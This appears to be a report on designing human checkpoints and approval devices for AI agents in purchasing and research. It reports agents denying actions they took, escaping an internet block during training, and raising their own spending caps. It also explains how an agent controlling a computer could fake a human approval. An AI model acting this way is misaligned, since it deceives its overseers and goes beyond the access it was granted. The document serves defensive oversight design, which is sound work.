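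Carroll argues that companies automate laboratory work one procedure at a time, starting with those that laboratories run at enormous scale. A machine that performs the same test a million times repays the cost of designing it, but laboratories run most procedures too rarely to justify one. He expects machines to take over these rare tasks only around the time they can do skilled manual work in general, such as plumbing and electrical repairs. Until then, automating the common procedures shifts scientists' time to the rare ones. Carroll writes that if a machine had done all his gene cloning, he would just have spent longer at the microscope.

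A scientist whom Hou and colleagues interviewed said his workplace had considered using AI to place fragile clusters of cells under a microscope, but decided that a person was more efficient and reliable. He added that some tasks may come up only once, so training a machine for them is not worthwhile.

Carroll says he is predicting the order in which tasks will be automated, not what machines will ever be able to do. His prediction assumes that each task needs its own machine, or at least its own engineering, and several companies are trying to change that. Michelle Lee, whose start-up Medra AI wants general-purpose robots to use ordinary laboratory equipment, told Nautilus that an automated centrifuge costs $80,000 and a normal one $2,000. Laboratories use an estimated 8,000 to 10,000 kinds of instrument, and manufacturers have automated a few hundred of them. A robot that could operate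 the cheaper, ordinary versions would make many rare tasks possible to automate at once. Goldberg called Lee's plan to use humanoids within three years "science fiction", and Lee put full human dexterity five to ten years away.

The five practice runs in Artificial Analysis's test matter more here than the overall score. If a model can learn a new task from five attempts and its own notes, being rare does little to protect that task from automation. So far, models have done this only in simulation and only for some tasks.

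### Know-how that nobody has written down

Chahyadinata found it hard to teach an undergraduate where to aim in a mouse's brain. "Sometimes you just see it," she told Nautilus. A primate researcher interviewed by Hou and colleagues can tell about 15 chimpanzees apart by sight and said that others cannot. A fusion scientist said there was not always a clear right answer when he had to decide whether a set of measurements was acceptable or whether something in the instrument or the surroundings had spoiled it.

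A language model trained on text cannot learn what nobody wrote down, but this is a barrier only while text is the main way to teach machines. Remote-controlled demonstrations record a skill without anyone having to explain it, and Lee describes correcting a robot much as one would a new research assistant, by watching it and telling it to go deeper or try again. Cameras don't record what the hand feels, so some skills will take longer to automate than others. Still, unwritten skills may resist automation only until someone has a reason to record an expert at work.

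The fusion scientist's judgement served as a control because he was deciding whether to trust a result. If his laboratory automated that step badly, false data could go through. Chahyadinata's surgery is probably harder to automate, but it is production work, and somebody else could check what it creates.

### Waits set by nature

A neuroscientist in the same interviews spends six months acquiring and training rats before an experiment, and faster software does not make the rats learn faster. Cells also take time to divide, and a clinical trial that measures five-year survival takes at least five years, however quickly an AI system proposed the drug.

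Machines can fill such waits by running many experiments in parallel, but people usually remove a wait by finding a different route to the same result. Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* describes how OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected an AI agent to a robotic laboratory that makes proteins without living cells and so avoids the wait for them to grow. Over more than 36,000 reactions, the agent cut the cost of producing a protein by 40% compared with a published benchmark.

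A clinical trial can shorten the wait for results by measuring something early that predicts the later outcome, such as tumour size instead of survival. This can save years, but if the early measure is a poor predictor, regulators may approve a drug that does not help anyone live longer. People sometimes learn things during a natural wait that the shortcut misses, so a company that removes one should ask what people used to learn by the end of it.

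### Steps that people keep for themselves

The fusion scientist also said that, because the data matter so much, "people are much more comfortable trusting another person" to validate them. He did not say that a machine would necessarily do worse. Other steps stay with people because customers want to speak to a person, carriers want a human signature, or laws require human involvement, such as Washington state's requirement for a physician's review.

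This resistance ends when a customer changes its mind, a company rewrites a contract or a legislature amends a law. Better technology alone does not end it. The change could come decades after machines become better at the work, or in a single afternoon while they are still worse at it.

Sometimes a preference for people over AI is based on a calculation about errors. The neuroscientist with the rats weighed the time AI would save him against the time he would lose if it made a mistake. Suppose AI advice saved two hours per operation, but a fatal mistake wasted 1,000 hours of training and preparation. The advice would be worth taking only if it caused fewer than one fatal mistake per 500 operations. This kind of preference should fade as evidence about error rates improves, whereas a wish to deal with a person may not.

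A step that exists only because of a rule, such as the 24-hour wait for new suppliers, stays until somebody decides to remove it, and whoever writes the rule can state what the step is for. Other steps resist automation because of physical or technical limits that nobody chose, such as the variation in mouse skulls or the clumsiness of robots.

### What the A-Lab does without people

The A-Lab, which the University of California, Berkeley, and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory operate together, is mostly automated. Robots mix powders, bake them in ovens, scan the products with X-rays and test how well battery materials conduct ions. An AI agent interprets the results and proposes the next experiments. According to Scientific American, the lab runs experiments roughly 100 times as fast as a human researcher, all night if necessary.

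The robots cannot always recover when a rack jams, a sample spills or an ingredient runs out. When they can't, work stops and a graduate student gets an email and a Slack message. The student can log in remotely, check the lab's cameras and try to fix the problem. People also maintain and improve the machines, set the direction of research and decide what to test next.

A jammed rack is something like an accidental version of what the nuclear industry calls a hold point, because work waits until a person responds. But the person is there to restart the robots, and none of those faults has anything to do with whether the lab's conclusions are right.

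The lab's best-known problem was with its conclusions. In 2023 a paper in *Nature* reported that the A-Lab had made dozens of new materials on its own in a matter of days. Outside researchers then questioned whether the materials were really new and whether the data supported the claims, and the paper later needed a correction. The robots had made and scanned the samples without help, so nothing in the physical work would have prompted anyone to stop and question the results. People were needed to unjam racks, but the paper turned out to need a human check on a part of the process that ran smoothly.

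Steps that involve a person can also go wrong. A biochemist told Hou and colleagues about a labmate who left an incubator door open, which ended an experiment and delayed the work by weeks. She wanted an AI system to monitor the door.

### An economic model of physical bottlenecks

Some economists have asked whether physical work could keep people employed even if AI can do all cognitive work. Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, starts from a model by the economist Pascual Restrepo in which AI can do any task given enough computing power. In that model, machines take over all essential work as computing power grows, and workers' share of income falls towards zero. Bara adds Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks people find easy, such as grasping an object, are often far harder for computers than tasks people find hard, such as mathematics.

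In Bara's version, people or computers can do each task, and tasks differ in how much computing power it would take to replace an hour of human work. Physical tasks need much more than cognitive ones. Some of them are also bottlenecks, meaning the economy cannot keep growing unless more of the task gets done or each extra unit of it becomes enormously valuable.

Suppose computing power eventually stops growing, at a level too low to replace everyone who does an essential physical task. Some people must then keep doing the task. Because everything else depends on it, moving even a little labour back to it is worth a great deal, and those workers keep a share of the economy's income.

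If computing power grows without limit, this argument fails for any task with a finite price. People keep a task only if its price is infinite, meaning that no amount of computing power would replace them. Bara's result therefore depends on assuming either that computing power has a ceiling or that the price is infinite. He acknowledges that in practice the outcome depends on whether the price is truly infinite or just extremely large.

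In his own numerical example, replacing an hour of physical work takes a finite amount of computing power, ten million times as much as replacing an hour of cognitive work. Total computing power grows by about 22% a year, so machines can do all the cognitive work after 11.5 years and all the physical work after about 92 years, when workers' share of income reaches zero.

The 92-year estimate depends heavily on its inputs. If computing power doubled every year instead, the same calculation would give about 27 years. The example also assumes that the computing power needed for physical work stays fixed, although better software and more training data could reduce it. Each tenfold reduction would bring the date forward by 11.5 years at Bara's growth rate. In Playground's faster projection, the cost of a hard robot task falls about tenfold in one year, though that figure is in dollars and for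 a particular benchmark.

The model helps show what permanent resistance to automation would require, but it is not a guide to oversight because it covers who does the work, not who checks it. For example, a person could keep a well-paid job lifting cartons for 92 years and never have the power to stop a payment.

### Who could take over the dock count

In the dock count, a person does two separate jobs. Opening cartons and lifting out filters is physically awkward because suppliers pack goods differently and boxes arrive dented or taped twice. Counting the filters once they are on a bench is easy to automate with a camera. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* already describes a model that uses raw video to assess whether a robot's task has succeeded, and counting identical objects in plain view is a simpler problem in most respects.

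Unpacking is the job here that resists automation, but it doesn't check anything. If the company kept people wherever machines struggled, the worker would still open cartons while a camera supplied the number that triggers payment. The worker would be visible at the dock but would have no part in the payment unless the company had given them a way to stop it.

Like the carton scale, the camera would preserve the check as long as the purchasing agents could not alter its reading. If an AI model controlled a robot that both unpacked and counted, the count would again be an agent's report. In tests by Bhamidipaty and colleagues, Claude Fable 5.1, controlling a simulated robot, denied entering a private office in 62 of 100 runs despite knowing or suspecting that it had. The tests were designed to bring out failures, so that rate is weak evidence about ordinary use. But the five Claude models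 in the study behaved well almost every time when the same situations came as written questions, and often misread their surroundings when controlling a robot. A model's good answers in text would therefore not be enough reason to trust its count as a robot.

Other steps in the purchasing workflow show the same mismatch between how hard a step is to automate and what it checks.

| Step | Why it stays with people, or stays slow | What would change that | What it checks |
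|---|---|---|---|
| Opening cartons and lifting out the filters | Packaging varies | A cheap robot that copes with mixed packaging | Nothing |
| Counting filters on the bench | Habit, mostly | A camera | Quantity |
| Judging whether a dented filter will still seal | Unwritten know-how | Recorded examples of good and bad filters | Quality |
| Running a sample filter for a week | The test takes a week | A shorter test that predicts the same result | Quality, if someone reads the result |
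| Repacking an odd-sized return twice a year | Too rare to automate | A general-purpose robot | Nothing |
| Signing the carrier's delivery note | The carrier wants a person's signature | A new contract | Only that a pallet came |

How hard a step is to automate is therefore a poor guide to its value as a control. Unpacking and handling odd-sized returns may stay with people longest, but neither would catch a short delivery. Counting would, and it is probably the easiest of the six steps to automate.

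A difficult step that does check something may not stay difficult. Suppose the company never required a person to inspect dented filters, because only a person could. Once a machine can do it, the manager who buys the machine sees a saving on labour and may not realise that the inspector was also the only person who ever refused a bad batch. An agent may not even have to wait for better robots, since it could hire a person to do the physical part. If the company wants to keep the inspector's judgement or power to refuse, it needs to make payment depend on them while the inspector is still there.

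## Choosing where to place the checkpoint

To make the dock count control payments, the company has to choose which action will wait and what a person will look at before that action goes ahead. The two can be in different places. A company can find both in four steps:

1. Map the workflow, starting from the harmful outcome and listing every route that leads to it.
2. Mark the irreversible actions on the map.
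3. Find the points that every path to those actions must cross.
4. Keep the points where a person can check the work against evidence that the agents did not produce.

The harmful outcome is money leaving the company for goods that never arrived. A map that started from the order would miss payments with no order behind them, so it is better to work backwards from the bank. An accountant might go through three months of bank statements, which no agent can edit, and find that money left through invoice payments, a company card, deposits and direct debits for subscriptions, although the managers had thought of purchasing as invoice payments only.

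| Action | Can the company undo it? | Does every payment pass through it? | What a person could check it against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a supplier | Yes, until it orders | No, repeat orders skip it | Trade references |
| Placing an order | Usually, until the goods ship | No, subscriptions renew without one | Stock on the shelves |
| Accepting a delivery | Often, for a few weeks | No, deposits come before any delivery | The cartons |
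| Matching the invoice | Yes | No, card purchases skip it | Only documents |
| Changing a supplier's bank details | Yes, until the next payment | No | A call to a number already on file |
| Releasing money | Rarely | Yes, once the company closes the card and direct debits | The dock count |

Releasing money is the only step here that the company can rarely undo and that every payment can be made to go through. But a manager approving the release on a screen can't see the cartons. The company should therefore have someone inspect and count the cartons at the dock, and block each payment unless the count supports it.

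Some payments, such as deposits on goods not yet made and fees for cleaning contracts, have no cartons to count. The company can still hold these payments at the same checkpoint but ask for different evidence. For cleaning, this could be confirmation from an employee whose office was cleaned. For deposits, the best available check may be a call to the supplier and a cap on the amount. The payment system should determine which evidence is needed, because an agent that could label a purchase of filters as a service could bypass the count, whether by mistake or on purpose.

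The fourth step also depends on how the evidence reaches the reviewer. A manager who reads only an agent's summary of a supplier's invoice is relying on the agent, even though the agents didn't produce the invoice.

If no single point lies on every path, a company can use several checkpoints that together cover all the paths. Each one needs its own reviewer, though, so closing a little-used route is usually cheaper. If a point lies on every path but offers no independent evidence, a reviewer there can still delay or refuse the action, but a fixed spending limit may work better.

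### Approving orders or releasing payments

Having a manager approve every order would stop a mistake at the earliest moment, so it may seem safer than counting deliveries. Suppose the agents place 300 orders a week, which suppliers combine into 50 deliveries. Approving the orders at two minutes each would take ten hours, as would counting the deliveries at 12 minutes each.

Having the manager approve orders takes the same ten hours but gives the company much weaker evidence, because the manager mostly reads the reasons the agents wrote for ordering the goods. A payment lock tied to the count catches short deliveries, second invoices for the same goods, and payments that have no order. Order approval misses all three because it happens before any delivery or second invoice, and a payment with no order never goes through it.

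Approving steps one by one can also miss problems that only appear when the steps are viewed together. OpenAI has described a case in which each step a long-running model took could look acceptable while the whole sequence led to an outcome nobody would have approved. After incidents like this, the company paused internal use of the model and began monitoring whole sequences of actions. Similarly, a purchasing manager might reasonably approve forty separate $450 orders without noticing that they all went to one new supplier. A payment system that adds up what each supplier is due would show the $18,000 total.

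Order approval can catch an order for far too many filters, which the dock count would let through. The company can hold only orders for more than twice the usual quantity, which might be half a dozen a week, instead of having a person read 300 orders.

An order should have its own checkpoint when the supplier will not take the goods back, because placing it is then an irreversible action. For example, an order for filters cut to an unusual size commits the company as soon as the supplier starts cutting, and refusing to pay later may only start a legal dispute.

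### Grading actions by what the company can undo

The same reasoning leads to a graded scheme, in which an agent's freedom depends on what each action could do. AWS's baseline is a simple example that lets agents read freely but requires stricter approval for payments and deletions. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) gives a more detailed scheme for agents that manage Kubernetes, software that runs programs across many servers.

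By default, these agents can only read. Where possible, they change a live system by submitting a pull request, a written proposal that a person can review, with a history that makes the change easier to reverse. An agent may not delete a running program or change the parts of the system that control the servers or house the agents. If it tries to delete a program, it receives a refusal and an instruction to open a pull request instead, so that a person can decide whether to remove the program.

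The scheme also forbids agents from cutting the number of running copies of a program to zero, because this has much the same effect as deleting it. Similarly, a purchasing company's rule about "payments" is of little use if an agent can still buy gift cards or approve a credit to a supplier's account.

Podala Narasimha designs the controls on the assumption that an attacker already directs everything the agent does, so the servers rather than the model enforce the limits. Podala Narasimha supports the scheme with reasoning and four worked attack scenarios, but doesn't measure how many attacks it stops or how much it slows work.

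A version for the purchasing agents might look like this:

| Tier | Actions | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Free | Reading stock levels, catalogues and invoices | The agent acts and the software keeps a log |
| Free within limits | Ordering standard goods that the supplier will take back | The agent acts up to a set quantity, and larger orders wait |
| Needs a person | Releasing payments, changing bank details, ordering made-to-measure goods | The action waits |
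| Forbidden | Deleting invoices or delivery counts, entering a count, changing these tiers | The software refuses |

The forbidden actions are those that would damage the checkpoint. Deleting an invoice is technically reversible, because the company could restore it from a backup. But if the invoice was the only sign of a problem, nobody would know to restore it.

An action's tier can also depend on what else the agent is able to do. Podala Narasimha draws on Meta's "Agents Rule of Two", which covers whether an agent's session takes in untrusted material, has access to sensitive data or powerful actions, and can change things or communicate externally. Serious harm usually requires all three. Reading a supplier's email is therefore fairly safe for an agent that can only draft a payment, but an agent that can also see the bank account and send money could immediately act on hostile instructions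 in the email. The company can divide the work between agents so that none has all three abilities, or require human approval whenever one session combines them.

### Slow checkpoints and fast stops

Under a graded scheme, most actions go ahead without prior review, so the company also needs a way to halt running agents. OpenAI uses both kinds of control on its own models. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides the handling of a model into research, use by staff and release to the public.

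OpenAI requires a model to pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report. The review covers both the model and its safeguards. If the evidence falls short, OpenAI may stop training or hold back the release.

OpenAI placed these reviews at the points where a model gains access to more systems or becomes available to more users. During research, the model runs in an isolated environment without internet access. Once staff use it for ordinary work, it can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and internal systems, which OpenAI regards as a large increase in risk. Before that step, OpenAI tests how the model behaves, partly by replaying records of earlier programming work. Before public release, OpenAI tests the model further, and outsiders also test its most capable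 models.

It would be impractical for people to approve every action during research. OpenAI mentions 10,000 agents working together on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question in the mathematics of fluids. People could not have read each command, but they can review the model once before staff start using it. This resembles the choice between checking 300 orders and checking 50 payments, on a far larger scale.

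OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) proposes a slow checkpoint inside the research stage too. Developers would have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from trial and feedback. OpenAI would like this documentation to become a full safety case, but calls that an aspiration.

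The fast control is a central halt system. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, it tracks the jobs that run models across the company's research computers and stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Output also stops if the halt system itself fails. As 日本時事新聞 explains, the system acts on the shared machinery that runs the models, so it works even if a researcher's own program has no stop function. The delay occurs because stored permissions take a moment to expire, and OpenAI is trying to reduce it to zero.

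An incident on 20 September shows why it matters how quickly a run is halted. An agent in training reached the internet from an environment that should have blocked access. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*, reports that an alert fired about 12 minutes after the agent's first successful query, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The run should have stopped automatically but did not, and staff stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert.

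If the person who acknowledged the alert had immediately ordered a halt, which takes 35 seconds, the agent would have been online for about 16 minutes instead of more than two and a half hours. Even an instant halt would not have undone anything the agent sent in the first 12 minutes. The 35 seconds also don't include the time someone needs to notice the problem and decide to intervene.

When a reviewer is absent or undecided, a checkpoint delays the work, whereas a workflow with only a fast stop lets the harm continue. Hold points and witness points differ in much the same way. OpenAI's halt system stops output if the system itself breaks down, but it cannot stop output over a problem that nobody has noticed.

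The difference is expensive for actions that take less than a second. If a faulty purchasing agent sent one $6,000 payment every second, the company would pay out $210,000 in the 35 seconds a halt takes, plus whatever the agent sent before anyone decided to act. A payment lock would block all of these payments. The halt is more useful for actions in the free tiers. If an agent began placing the same small order every minute, somebody would have to cancel a few dozen orders after a halt, but staff would not have had to approve thousands of harmless ones.

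OpenAI largely conducts its own reviews, a weakness that its halt system does not share. Its internal Safety Advisory Group may examine decisions at each stage, and a safety and security committee on the board of the OpenAI Foundation oversees them. That committee is further from the work than the researchers, but delaying a release hurts the organisation it belongs to. The NRC's rule that inspectors must not have performed the work they inspect would be a minimum here. Outside testers with the power to block a release would be more independent.

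### Santander's protocol for deciding when not to automate

The four-step procedure finds places for a checkpoint but does not rank the human roles a company might lose. Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica propose a scoring protocol for ranking them in *When Not to Automate* (July 2026). They work at Santander AI Lab, part of the Spanish banking group, but the protocol is a research proposal and not the bank's official policy.

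A role goes through five gates in order, and the process ends as soon as it fails one. The first gate tests whether automation saves enough money to be worth considering. The other four each produce a risk score between 0 and 1.

| Gate | What it measures | Passing score | Outcome if the role fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Net benefit | Saving from automation | At least 15% | Preserve: keep the human role |
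| 2. Tacit knowledge | Loss of judgement that is hard to rebuild | Below 0.70 | Preserve |
| 3. Resilience | Exposure when automated systems fail together | Below 0.70 | Preserve |
| 4. Regulation | Cost and likelihood of having to bring people back | Below 0.70 | Hybrid: AI acts and a person supervises |
| 5. Trust | Damage to relations with customers, the public and staff | Below 0.70 | Augment: AI assists and a person decides |
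| Final check | Weighted average of the four risk scores | Below 0.60 | Hybrid |

A role that passes every check gets the fourth outcome, which is to automate it and re-evaluate it every quarter. The final check, on the average risk score, uses a lower threshold than the individual gates because several moderate risks can add up. A role that scored 0.65 on all four risks would pass every gate but fail the final check.

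Of the four outcomes, only "preserve" and "augment" clearly leave a decision with a person. "Hybrid" could mean that a supervisor must approve each action or only that the supervisor reads a weekly report, so a company that gets this outcome still has to decide whether the AI system must wait for approval before it acts.

#### Recomputing the invoice example

One of the worked examples is invoice data entry, which is close to the work of the purchasing agents. It scores 0.00 for tacit knowledge, 0.23 for resilience, 0.07 for regulation and 0.13 for trust. The weights are 0.30, 0.25, 0.30 and 0.15, so the weighted average is

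0.30 × 0.00 + 0.25 × 0.23 + 0.30 × 0.07 + 0.15 × 0.13 = 0.098.

This agrees with the published figure of 0.10 and is far below 0.60, so the outcome is "automate". Different weights could not change that outcome, because a weighted average cannot exceed the highest of the four scores, which is 0.23 here.

The other three examples fail a gate. Deciding how to respond to failures in the bank's live systems scores 0.82 for resilience, because there is no manual fallback and five other automated systems depend on the role. Senior reviews of software design score 0.80 for tacit knowledge. The outcome for both is "preserve". Coaching managers scores 0.83 for trust, so its outcome is "augment". A simple cost comparison would have favored automating all four, since automation was assumed to save 50% on each.

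#### How much the scores can bear

Rodríguez Arias and colleagues acknowledge the main weaknesses. The weights and thresholds come from a consensus among the lab's staff, and nobody has fitted them to data on the outcomes of real automation decisions. The four roles are stylised profiles. A study of past decisions is under way but has no results yet. Two analysts could also disagree on questions such as how much expert judgement a role requires, and nobody has measured how often they would.

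Unlike an informal discussion, the protocol lets an auditor see why a role was automated and who approved any change to the weights. It calculates scores from 40 recorded inputs using fixed formulas, without a language model. Rodríguez Arias and colleagues warn that an institution could adjust the settings to justify a decision it had already made to save money, though the record of changes would at least expose this.

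They report that the deciding threshold would have to rise by at least 14% to change the outcomes, so the conclusions don't depend on whether it is 0.70 or 0.75. This doesn't show that the scores measure the right things, and one input appears to work in the wrong direction. A role that currently detects new kinds of threat gets a lower resilience risk than one that does not, which makes it easier to automate, although one would expect the loss of that detection to count as a reason for keeping the role. Under the published formulas, the difference is about 0.17. The breakdown-response role failed its gate by only 0.12, so an input of this size can decide the result.

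The larger problem for the dock count is what the inputs leave out. Suppose counting needs no experience, the company has documented it well, a wrong count has a high impact, staff could still count by hand if a machine failed, and no law requires a person to do it. With plausible values for the remaining inputs, the count scores about 0.14 for tacit knowledge, 0.20 for resilience and under 0.10 for the other two, and the outcome is to automate it.

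That might be a good decision if the replacement were a camera, but the score would be the same if the replacement were software that copied the quantity from the invoice. None of the 40 inputs records whether a step supplies evidence that no other step does. The protocol is better suited to assessing what an organisation would lose if it removed a role than to choosing a chokepoint.

#### The warning about automation density

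The protocol also has a measure for whole processes, because a series of individually reasonable decisions can leave nobody in a process at all. Rodríguez Arias and colleagues define the automation density, ρ, as

ρ = minutes of work in subtasks marked "automate" ÷ minutes of work in all subtasks.

A process triggers a warning if ρ is 0.80 or more, unless regulation requires human involvement in at least one of its subtasks. In one example, a loan process has five subtasks of equal length. If all five are automated, ρ is 1.00 and the warning appears. If a person supervises the underwriting because the law requires it, ρ is 0.80, which still meets the threshold, but no warning appears because of the legal requirement.

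This warning is useful for detecting a process that no longer involves any people, but weighting by time makes it a poor measure of control. Suppose the automated purchasing steps would take a person 60 minutes per delivery and the dock count takes 12. Then ρ = 60 ÷ 72 = 0.83, and the warning appears even though no payment can leave without the count. If the worker took 20 minutes instead, ρ would fall to 0.75 and the warning would disappear, although the check would be no better. A company could also avoid the warning by leaving a long filing task to a person who has no control over the process.

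The exception for legal requirements has a similar flaw. A legally required signature cancels the warning no matter how little the signer examines, but a voluntary dock count does not.

### What the law already requires

Most of the placement decisions above are voluntary. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand a system's limits, stay alert to the risk of over-relying on it, override its output and stop it. This general duty is closer to a fast stop than to a checkpoint, because it does not require the system to wait for a person.

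The Act does contain a true checkpoint for remote biometric identification, which recognises people at a distance, for example from camera footage. An organisation may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. This is a form of two-person control. EU or national lawmakers can make exceptions in policing, migration, border control and asylum where they consider the requirement disproportionate.

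The rule sensibly places the wait between the match and any action against the person. But it requires two reviewers, not two sources of evidence, and both reviewers may well make the same mistake if they compare the same blurred photograph with the same file. Checking where the suspect was that day could help more than adding a third reviewer.

None of these duties applies yet. The EU has postponed its requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists by area, including biometrics, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026, *Regulating AI Agents*).

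Even then, many agents will remain outside the requirements. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but are not necessarily high-risk. An agent that screens job applicants would normally be high-risk, because employment is on the Act's list of high-risk areas. Paying for air filters is not on that list, so Article 14 will not require the company to keep its dock count. Gardhouse and colleagues also doubt that the Act's approach to oversight suits systems meant to work largely without people.

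Rules not written for AI can be stricter. EU Directive 2001/83/EC requires a medicine manufacturer to have a Qualified Person, a named individual with set qualifications and experience. Before a batch goes on sale, that person must certify in a register that the manufacturer made and checked it as the law and the product's authorisation require. A member state can suspend the person while it investigates them for neglecting these duties.

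The Qualified Person may rely on laboratory results and colleagues' records instead of watching every stage of production or running every test. The law requires the certificate at batch release, the last point before the medicine goes out to pharmacies and patients and becomes very hard to recover. This requirement applies however the factory makes the medicine, so a manufacturer that handed production and testing to AI agents would still need a certificate for every batch it sold.

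## Building a step that only a person can complete

The payment lock works only if the company can tell a dock worker's count from an agent's. Suppose the worker types "200" into a tablet, which sends the number to the payment system. If an agent can also use the tablet, it can send the same number under the same login. The payment system then receives identical messages whether or not anyone opened a carton.

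Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues (2026) give this problem its first formal treatment in *I-HITL*, short for "inalienable human-in-the-loop", an approval step from which an agent cannot remove the person. Their model has three parties: a person, the computer the person uses, and a service that carries out the action, such as a payment system. They assume that the agent fully controls the computer, since it might escape its restrictions or be influenced by hostile text. They also assume that the service is honest and does exactly what the person approved.

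### Completeness and approval-binding

An approval system has to meet two requirements. Completeness means the service accepts an approval if a person approves the action and nobody interferes. Approval-binding means the service accepts an approval for an action only if a person saw a request for that action and agreed to it.

Either requirement is easy to meet alone. A payment system that refuses every payment is approval-binding, and one that makes every payment is complete. Approval-binding rules out the misuse of genuine approvals as well as forgery. If a manager approves a $60 payment and the agent uses that approval to release $6,000, the system has failed this requirement.

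Neither requirement guarantees that a genuine approval arrives, because an agent that controls the computer can always drop or delay messages. This does little harm at the dock as long as the system waits for the worker's approval before paying. If the system instead paid unless the worker objected, an agent could release the money by dropping the objection.

### Why the agent's own computer cannot carry the approval

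Breckenridge and colleagues prove that no system can meet both requirements if every message between the person and the service passes through the agent's computer. The proof works by impersonation:

1. Suppose the system is complete. Then some exchange of messages leads the payment system to accept an approval for $6,000.
2. The person's part in that exchange is to respond to what the computer shows them. The agent can see the same things, so it can run a simulated person that responds as the real one would when approving.
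3. The agent sends the simulated responses to the payment system, which receives exactly what it would have received from a real approval and therefore accepts.
4. The real person never saw a request, so the system is not approval-binding.

The argument does not depend on how well the software is written. It applies to the approval prompts in most current agent software, where the "yes" is a signal from a program on the same machine as the agent. Restricting the agent's permissions often keeps it away from that signal, as Breckenridge and colleagues accept, but only while the restrictions hold.

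The proof assumes that the agent can produce any response a person could. A puzzle that only people can solve would break this assumption, but traditional tests for telling people from bots are becoming less effective against agents. The proof also assumes that the person and the service share no secret at the start. A password is a shared secret only until the person first types it, because the agent can read it then. A printed list of single-use codes is better, since a used code is worthless. But a code only shows that a person was present, not what they agreed to, so the agent could show the manager a request for $60 and attach the code to a payment of $6,000.

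### What a trusted device has to do

A trusted device is a device outside the agent's control that a person uses to see and approve an action. Adding one makes security possible but does not guarantee it. Breckenridge and colleagues work out the exact requirement, which is at least one protected link between the device and the person and at least one between the device and the service.

| Link | One of these is enough |
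|---|---|
| Between the device and the person | The device can show the person something the agent cannot read, or the person can enter something that the agent cannot fake |
| Between the device and the service | The service can send the device something the agent cannot read, or the device can send something that the agent cannot fake |

Write *conf* for a channel that the agent cannot read and *auth* for one where it cannot alter or insert messages. With T for the device, H for the person and S for the service, the condition is

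[conf(T→H) or auth(H→T)] and [conf(S→T) or auth(T→S)].

Both halves are necessary to prevent impersonation. If the agent can read everything the device shows and fake everything the person enters, it can impersonate the person, and if it can read everything the service sends and fake everything the device sends, it can impersonate the device.

Breckenridge and colleagues describe approval methods that work, to show that the condition is also sufficient. In each, the device holds a secret signing key and the service holds a matching verification key, which can check signatures but not make them. The person might enter the payment details using buttons that no software can press, and the device then signs them. Or the device could show the payment and a new code on a private screen. The person can safely type that code into the agent's computer because it works only for the payment the device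 just displayed.

The service also has to obtain the right verification key. If the key arrives through the agent's computer, the agent can substitute its own, and every later check will accept the agent's signatures as valid. Many devices prevent this with attestation, which is evidence, traceable to the manufacturer, that a genuine device generated the key. The key can also be registered in person at a trusted place, such as a bank branch. A company with one loading dock could have someone carry each new device to an isolated computer and record its key there.

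### Which devices pass

Few common approval methods meet the condition. The table follows the classification by Breckenridge and colleagues, which relies partly on public documentation because some of the apps are closed-source.

| Device or method | Screen the agent cannot fake | Input the agent cannot operate | Attested key | Key the user cannot copy out | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code by email or text message | No | No | No | No | Fails |
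| Authenticator app with six-digit codes | No | No | No | No | Fails |
| Security key without a screen | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Fails |
| Push-approval app, such as Duo Mobile | Yes | Yes, with a fingerprint or face | No | Yes | Fails |
| World app | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Fails |
| Ledger hardware wallet, key from a recovery phrase | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Weak form |
| Ledger hardware wallet, purpose-built app | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Strong form |
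| Wultra Talisman, a bank-issued token | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Strong form |
| Countersign phone app | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Strong form |

An emailed code proves only that someone or something could read the inbox. Personal agents often have access to their user's email. Breckenridge and colleagues tested ten models with this access, and nine raised their own spending cap at least once in 20 runs. Circle, whose wallet they tested, now warns users to keep agents out of the inbox. That warning is sensible, but the control then depends on every user following it.

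Authenticator apps generate codes on a separate phone, but the secret used to generate them usually appears on the computer screen during setup, where an agent could record it. Each code is also valid for any action within its time window, and the app never shows which action the person is approving.

The screenless security key fails in the most instructive way, because it is otherwise very secure. The device protects its signing key, proves where that key came from and requires a physical touch. But a person who touches it has to trust the computer's description of what they are approving. If the computer displays $60 but sends the device a request for $6,000, the touch approves $6,000.

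A hardware wallet, which people mostly use to hold cryptocurrency, adds the missing screen. The person reads the payment on the device itself, so pressing its button means agreeing to that payment. The Talisman works similarly and asks for a PIN on its own keypad. For the Ledger wallets, however, the result covers only what the hardware can support, so a company would still need someone to write an app that displays and signs its approvals.

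Push-approval apps come close. Duo Mobile can show the action and ask for a fingerprint, but the service cannot verify that the signing key belongs to a genuine copy of the app. A company that trusts Duo to check this might get strong protection on Android phones if it also turned off fallback codes sent by text message. But it would receive only Duo's report that someone approved, not a signature it could show an auditor. The app from World, which identifies people by scanning their irises, fails because its default approval is a tap on the screen, which software can imitate.

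### Weak and strong forms

The weak form of inalienable approval works only if the person is honest and careful with the device, while the strong form works even if they try to hand the approvals to an agent.

A dock worker with 40 deliveries waiting on a Friday afternoon might find it convenient to let an agent sign for the ones that look fine. If the signing key comes from a recovery phrase, a list of words that lets the owner restore a lost wallet, the worker can type those words into the agent's computer and the agent can sign from then on. A key that never leaves the device prevents this. The same Ledger wallet can provide either kind of key, depending on which one the app uses.

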